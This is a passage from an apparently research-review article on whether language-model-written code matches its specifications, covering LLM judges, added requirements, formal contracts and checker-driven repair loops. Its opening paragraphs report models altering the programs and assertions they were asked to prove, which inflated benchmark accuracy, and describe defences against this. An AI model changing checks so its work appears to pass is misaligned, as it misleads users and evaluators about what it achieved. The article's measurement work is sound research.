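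Xu and colleagues detected such changes by comparing the structure of the original and returned programs and requiring every original assertion to be present. Excluding the altered answers cut measured accuracy by about 20% in relative terms. On the older programs in the benchmark, for example, average first-attempt success fell from 23.7% to 17.9% for models without extended reasoning and from 38.1% to 30.8% for models with it.

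The comparison also rejects harmless edits, such as replacing a global variable with a named constant of the same value, so it does not measure deliberate cheating. But it is an easy way to make sure that each proof concerns the program the user supplied. Evaluators can similarly protect a pump test by keeping the expected times in a file the model can't edit.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a specification and a program and judge whether they match without running the code. It can assess requirements that don't show in the program's output, such as the use of a prescribed algorithm, and it can allow for choices the specification leaves open, but its judgment is not guaranteed to be correct.

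Wang and colleagues compared their formal specifications with HoarePrompt, which has a language model describe in words what is true at each point in a program and then decide whether the program meets its requirement. They ran HoarePrompt on 557 of their programs.

| Model using HoarePrompt | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.5% | 24.9% |
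| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 20.2% |

With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt had a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs, of 90.5%. The published figure for GPT-5.5's formal specifications is 25.6%, but it was scored more strictly. Rejecting a faulty program counted as a success only if the specification was also faithful, while HoarePrompt needed only the right verdict. Counting verdicts alone, the verifier accepted 25.2% of correct programs and 3.7% of faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 61%. HoarePrompt was still clearly better, but the study used contest problems, which are unusually precise, and didn't test timing.

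More reasoning did not always help. With GPT-5.5, extending HoarePrompt to work through loops step by step used nearly four times as much text and lowered its balanced accuracy to 71.3%.

Model judges also supplied the fidelity scores for LabCompiler's device code. Experts divided 100 protocols into steps and marked 376 of them as suitable for automation. Li and colleagues scored executability as the share of these steps for which the system produced code that passed the device's checks, including a simulation where one was available. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the code from 0 to 5 on its actions ($a$), its respect for experimental constraints ($c$) and its logic ($l$). Averaging the two judges gives the fidelity score

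$$F = 100 \cdot \frac{a + c + l}{15}.$$

A step without executable code scores zero for fidelity, so the fidelity score depends partly on executability. The table's last column divides fidelity by executability. If only code that passed the checks could earn points, this ratio is roughly the average fidelity of the code that ran.

| System | Executability | Fidelity | Fidelity of code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
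| LabCompiler | 63.3% | 53.8 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.4% | 46.4 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 42.3 | 88 |

LabCompiler's lead in fidelity may therefore come entirely from producing more code that runs, as with the simulators that models planned component by component. The division is approximate because the published scores are averages across protocols.

To check the judges' scores, eight biologists rescored 30% of the responses. Two of them scored each response independently, without knowing which system had produced it or how the judges had scored it. Across the tasks they reviewed, the experts' average differed from the judges' by between −1.6 and +1.8 points.

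This is good evidence that the judges are neither much too generous nor much too harsh on average, but it doesn't show that they can tell a faithful program from an unfaithful one. If experts gave two programs 100 and 0 and the judges gave them 0 and 100, both averages would be 50. Li and colleagues don't report how closely the judges agreed with the experts on individual programs, or how closely the two experts agreed with each other, although they collected the ratings needed to calculate both.

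An evaluator could also test the judges by planting faults. This would mean taking code that experts consider faithful, changing one volume or swapping two steps, and checking whether the score falls.

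## Whether clearer specifications and better feedback make code more faithful

When a program doesn't do what its user wanted, the user can write a clearer specification or tell the model what went wrong. A clearer specification may add a missing requirement or state the same requirements more formally. These changes have had very different results.

| Intervention | Example for the pump | What changes |
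|---|---|---|
| Adding an obligation | "After a pump run, start counting low readings afresh." | The specification allows fewer traces. |
| Restating an obligation | Write "every 2 seconds" as $s_{i+1} - s_i = 2$. | The wording changes, but the specification allows the same traces. |
| Reporting a violation | "The second reading came at 3 seconds and should have come at 2." | The specification stays the same, and the model learns what its program did. |

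Adding an obligation can't make an existing program more faithful. The controller without the line `low = 0` is faithful to the original four sentences, but it would violate the added sentence in the table. The most an addition can do is bring the specification closer to what the user wants. Studies of additions therefore measure how often models meet a requirement before and after someone states it, and many of the failures they count beforehand don't violate the original specification.

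### A DNS defence missing from all 42 programs

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models write network software and then attacked the programs. One task was to write a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. An attacker can try to send the resolver a forged answer before the real one arrives. One defence, 0x20 encoding, capitalises random letters in each query, as in `eXaMPle.cOm`, and rejects any answer that doesn't repeat the name exactly. An attacker who can't see the query has to guess the capitalisation.

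The security specification listed several defences but not this one, which appeared only in a one-line note in another document. Fourteen models each wrote three resolvers, and the attack succeeded against all 42. Yet when Li and colleagues separately asked the models which security checks a resolver needs, 13 of the 14 named this defence in at least one of three answers.

Li and colleagues then added a paragraph that required the defence, and the models wrote new resolvers. The attack now succeeded in 13 of 38 runs (34%). A second attack, which exploits resolvers that store an answer for too long, succeeded in 24% of runs before and after the change, although the specification already included a storage limit.

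This is strong evidence that a model may leave out a requirement it has information about until the specification includes it. With the new paragraph stating the requirement, five models went from failing every time to never failing, but Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax 2.5 still failed every time.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added a worked example to the rule that a resolver must reject claims about domains outside the answering server's authority. Four Claude models each wrote three resolvers with the example and three without. One attack that breaks this rule succeeded against 2 of the 12 resolvers in each condition. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have a real difficulty with the rule, but the sample is too small to show whether the example helped. Even a fall from two successes to none would not have been statistically significant ($p \approx 0.48$).

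The third experiment removed the rule against overlapping fragments from the specification of a program that reassembles messages from fragments. The two attacks that use overlaps then succeeded in 4 of 76 runs, compared with none of 84 with the rule in place. The other seven attacks also succeeded more often, in 17 of 273 runs instead of 9 of 294. This might mean that deleting one rule weakens the implementation of others, but the result is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and Li and colleagues present it only as an observation.

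The models also received a separate note listing the task's security properties. If that note still contained the overlap rule, the experiment removed only a repetition of the rule, which would explain why so few of the overlap attacks succeeded.

### One preamble for fifty tasks

In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether adding one set of rules to the prompt could improve programs for many tasks. The 50 tasks, such as calculating a partial refund or recording a payment, came from finance, healthcare and insurance. Five models attempted each task twice, once from the task text alone and once with the rules added before it as a 267-word preamble.

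The preamble requires, among other things, that programs store money as exact decimals or whole cents, that every time include a time zone, and that a repeated payment request take effect only once. Apart from a few references to time zones, the task texts don't mention these rules. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and the analysis before generating any code, and did not replace any program after receiving it. Nine checking programs then looked for one kind of defect each.

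| Model | Defects without the preamble | Defects with the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 23 |

The number of defects differed in 100 of the 250 pairs of programs, and the program written with the preamble had fewer in 95 of those pairs. This is good evidence that models apply general rules when a prompt contains them, but not that they follow the original requests more closely, since a refund function that uses inexact floating-point numbers may be faithful to a task that doesn't specify a number format.

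Dhuri wrote the tasks, the preamble and the checkers, and the checkers target the same rules as the preamble. But Bandit, an independent security scanner, also found fewer problems with the preamble, 11 instead of 53, so the design of the checkers probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Transmission errors cut off 14 programs written with the preamble and two written without it, which could have hidden some defects. Leaving out those pairs didn't change the direction of the result for any model.

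The study has two larger gaps. Dhuri did not test whether the programs performed their tasks, so the preamble may have made some of them worse in other respects. Dhuri also did not test a neutral preamble of the same length, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the rules themselves.

Two tasks already emphasised time zones in their text, and none of the programs written for them had a defect, with or without the preamble. Dhuri takes this as evidence that the preamble works by supplying missing constraints. The evidence is weak, because the preamble could not have reduced a defect count that was already zero.

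### Specifications that participants wrote themselves

In practice, someone has to notice that a requirement is missing. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave each of 72 participants one of two vaguely described tasks to complete with GPT-4o. One task was to write a function that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours", but the description didn't define those hours.

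Onagh and Nayebi randomly assigned 24 participants to each of three groups. One group prompted the model however they liked. Another first filled in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also covered conditions that must always hold, prohibited behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

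| Preparation | Average number of failed tests |
|---|---|
| No template | 21.54 |
| Short template | 19.67 |
| Detailed template | 11.38 |

The short template reduced failures by 9% and the detailed one by 47%. This suggests that organising a request helps much less than working out the obligations it leaves unstated. Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A simple comparison of the three groups gave $p < 0.001$. A model that adjusted for the task also estimated that the detailed template roughly halved the number of failures, but the 95% interval for that estimate ran from a 7% reduction to a 76% reduction. The reduction was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.205$).

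The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Filling in the detailed template made participants plan more, and Onagh and Nayebi describe the effect as coming from specification work rather than wording alone. The hidden tests drew partly on "plausible domain rules" that the task descriptions didn't contain. Edge cases and tie-breaking were both test categories and headings in the detailed template, so the template may have led participants to consider what the tests covered.

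Participants did not always include everything from their specifications in their prompts. Those with the detailed template mentioned 60% of the items they had specified, compared with 45% for those with the short template. Participants who mentioned more items had fewer failures, but the difference was not significant after adjustment.

### The same statements in two formats

To isolate the effect of form, Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, kept the content of five psychology theories fixed and varied how they were written. One theory was about how people keep track of where a memory came from. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turned each theory into a small program of 11 equations.

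Each theory came either as connected prose or as labelled instructions containing exactly the same phrases. A statement about the pump would look like this in the two formats:

```
With the pump off, if the tank level falls, then
the need for pumping rises.

HOLD FIXED: the pump off
INTERVENE: the tank level falls
REQUIRED DIRECTION: the need for pumping rises
```

Panossian expected the labels to make the two models' programs more alike. The experiment had 16 blocks, and in each a random draw decided which of two slots received which format, for a total of 320 programs. An evaluator then changed the inputs and compared how the outputs responded. If $d_{\text{prose}}$ and $d_{\text{labels}}$ are the average distances between the two models' programs for the same theory, the improvement is

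$$M = \frac{2\,(d_{\text{prose}} - d_{\text{labels}})}{d_{\text{prose}} + d_{\text{labels}}}.$$

If the distance fell from 10 to 8, for example, $M$ would be 0.22. The plan required an average of at least 0.15.

A second measure was how often a program was closer to the other model's program for the same theory than to that model's programs for different theories. Chance would give about 50%, and the plan required 80%. The results were between 46.9% and 52.3%.

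The hypothesis about changing a single input and the one about changing two at once both failed to meet the criteria. That result alone is not very informative, because each hypothesis had to pass 27 criteria under two ways of scaling the responses. For changes to two inputs, the labels brought the programs closer together, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the scaling and fell below the required level under one of the two methods.

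The near-chance results on the second measure are more informative, because they show that the labels did not make programs for the same theory recognisably alike. Perhaps the statements left so much open that no layout could have made the programs alike. The study also measured agreement between programs, not fidelity. It tested only two models, one of them from 2025, so it can't rule out a benefit for other models.

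### A correct contract that lowered the success rate

Ding tested restatement directly with 200 of the controlled music requests described earlier, which already stated every obligation in plain language. Four models answered each request three times under each of three conditions, producing 2,400 programs per condition.

| What the model received | Programs that met every obligation |
|---|---|
| The request | 556 (23.17%) |
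| The request and a correct formal contract | 448 (18.67%) |
| The request and a contract that a model derived from it | 421 (17.54%) |

The correct contract lowered the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 6.7. GPT-5.6-terra's success rate fell by 11.8 points, while GLM-5.2's hardly changed.

The effect also depended on the type of obligation. With the contract, the models met requirements on when notes begin 8.8 points more often and requirements on pitch 4.1 points more often, but met tempo requirements 15.6 points less often. One possible reason is that the contract describes tempo in several separate fields, which the model has to convert into the program's own units. For instance, 120 beats a minute at four beats to a cycle becomes 30 cycles a minute. Ding proposes that models struggle to reconcile the two versions of a request, but notes that this explanation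 came after the results and needs its own test.

The contracts that the model derived reduced success only slightly more than the correct contracts did, even though just 46 of the 600 were equivalent to the correct ones. Most of the drop in success therefore seems to come from having a second version of the request in the prompt, rather than from mistakes in that version.

The result applies to requests that are already clear. A formal contract could still help with an ambiguous request, because writing the contract would require someone to choose one meaning.

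### A repair loop that the checker controls

The same contracts were useful after a program had failed. Ding's repair loop runs the program, looks for violations and gives the model a report. For a pump controller that reads the tank every 3 seconds, such a report could contain the following:

```
Violated   a reading every 2 seconds while the pump is off
Observed   second reading at 3 s
Expected   second reading at 2 s
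Source     next_read += 3
Preserve   the other six obligations
```

The model proposes a new program, and the loop then takes these steps:

1. Check that the program uses only the supported part of the music language.
2. Run it for a fixed period.
3. Check every obligation in the contract, including those the earlier program met.
4. Accept the program if it meets them all.
5. Otherwise, send the model a new report, unless it has used up its attempts.

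The checker determines when a repair is complete because models can be wrong about their own work, as in the robot benchmark described earlier. Repeating the full check also catches some repairs that fix one violation by causing another. For example, a model could prevent a pump run from ending too early by deleting `pump.on()`, but the controller would then violate the requirement to start the pump after two low readings.

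Ding compared these reports with a general message that the program had failed. Both conditions used the same failed programs, number of attempts and checker. The main experiment allowed three attempts on each of 600 programs. A later experiment used 192 new expert requests and allowed eight attempts.

| Failed programs and repair model | Repaired after a general message | Repaired after a specific report |
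|---|---|---|
| 600 programs, GLM-5.2 | 31 (5.17%) | 96 (16.00%) |
| 600 programs, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 (4.33%) | 115 (19.17%) |
| 192 expert requests, GLM-5.2 | 0 | 17 (8.9%) |
| 192 expert requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 (0.5%) | 12 (6.3%) |

In the main experiment with GLM-5.2, 72 programs were repaired only with the specific report and seven only with the general message. This is good evidence that specific feedback helps, because the comparison is paired and the result held for both models. The experiment does not show which part of the report made the difference.

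A precise report of a fault can sometimes make the model unnecessary. For simple faults, such as a wrong constant or a fixed offset, Ding wrote rules that edit the program directly. A system that tried these rules first, and used a model only if they failed, repaired 91% of 1,200 programs with 79% fewer model calls than a model alone, which repaired 85%. The rules repaired all 936 programs with planted faults, but the combined system did no better than the model alone on programs written for expert requests.

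Feedback can't help with a requirement that nobody checks. The models that wrote DNS resolvers for Li and colleagues also had tests and up to three rounds of repair. All 42 resolvers lacked the defence but passed those tests at the first check, so the models had no test failures to repair.

### Why most programs stayed unrepaired

Even with specific reports, more than four in five of the 600 programs remained faulty. Neither kind of feedback repaired any of the 142 programs for expert requests, because of the mismatched track names described earlier. After Ding matched the names, 70 of these programs could enter the loop, but specific reports repaired only four with GLM-5.2 and one with DeepSeek.

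Technical failures account for some of the rest. In the GLM-5.2 experiment, 131 of the 600 pairs had such a failure in at least one condition, and Ding counted a failed run as an unsuccessful repair. Excluding these pairs and the 142 expert requests leaves at least 327 programs. The specific reports led to repairs in at most 96 of those, or at most 29%, so most of the programs that the loop could process stayed faulty.

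In the later experiment with expert requests, only 67 of the 192 initial programs produced a complete trace for the checker. Of these, GLM-5.2 repaired 17 and DeepSeek repaired 12. The loop accepts only programs that meet every obligation, so programs with several violations may also need more attempts than it allows.

### New information or repetition

One way to reconcile these results is that models benefit from new information but not from repetition. The paragraph about the DNS defence and Dhuri's preamble supplied requirements that had been missing or barely stated. A violation report adds information about what the program did. By contrast, the formal music contract and the labelled psychology statements repeated information the models already had, as did the list of rules that helped test writers only slightly more than the same rules in a paragraph. The component plans in DEVS-Gen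 also added no requirements, and they mostly helped simulators run rather than behave correctly.

"New information" is hard to define, though. Nearly all the models could name the DNS defence, so the new information in the added paragraph was that the user required it. A model could also, in principle, work out a violation report from the program and the request. If the report counts as new because it saves the model that work, a restatement could count as new for the same reason.

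Some results don't fit the explanation. Mere repetition should have no effect, but the formal contract made tempo worse and note timing better. In one case, repeating a rule also seems to have helped. Kimi 2.6 received the rule against overlapping fragments in a list of security properties, and none of its three programs enforced it. When it also received the full security specification, its programs did enforce the rule. That specification included other rules too, so the repetition may not have been the only cause.

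Ding also tested two parts of the violation report separately, the offending event and its location in the source code. In 600 programs with planted faults, the model repaired 85.0% in a single attempt with neither detail and 84.2% with both. If specific information helps, these details should have made some difference. But the planted faults may have been too easy to show a difference, since even without these details the success rate was far above the 16% for the mixed set of failures.

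Examples have also had mixed results. The worked example had no visible effect on compliance with the DNS rule, but examples of invalid inputs helped a great deal in Lim and colleagues' study of preconditions, probably because they showed that the function itself had to check for them.

A restatement can therefore add information when the original wording is ambiguous. For example, a model might implement "every 2 seconds" as a loop that pauses for 2 seconds after each reading. The formula $s_{i+1} - s_i = 2$ rules out that loop whenever a reading takes time, because the readings would then start more than 2 seconds apart.
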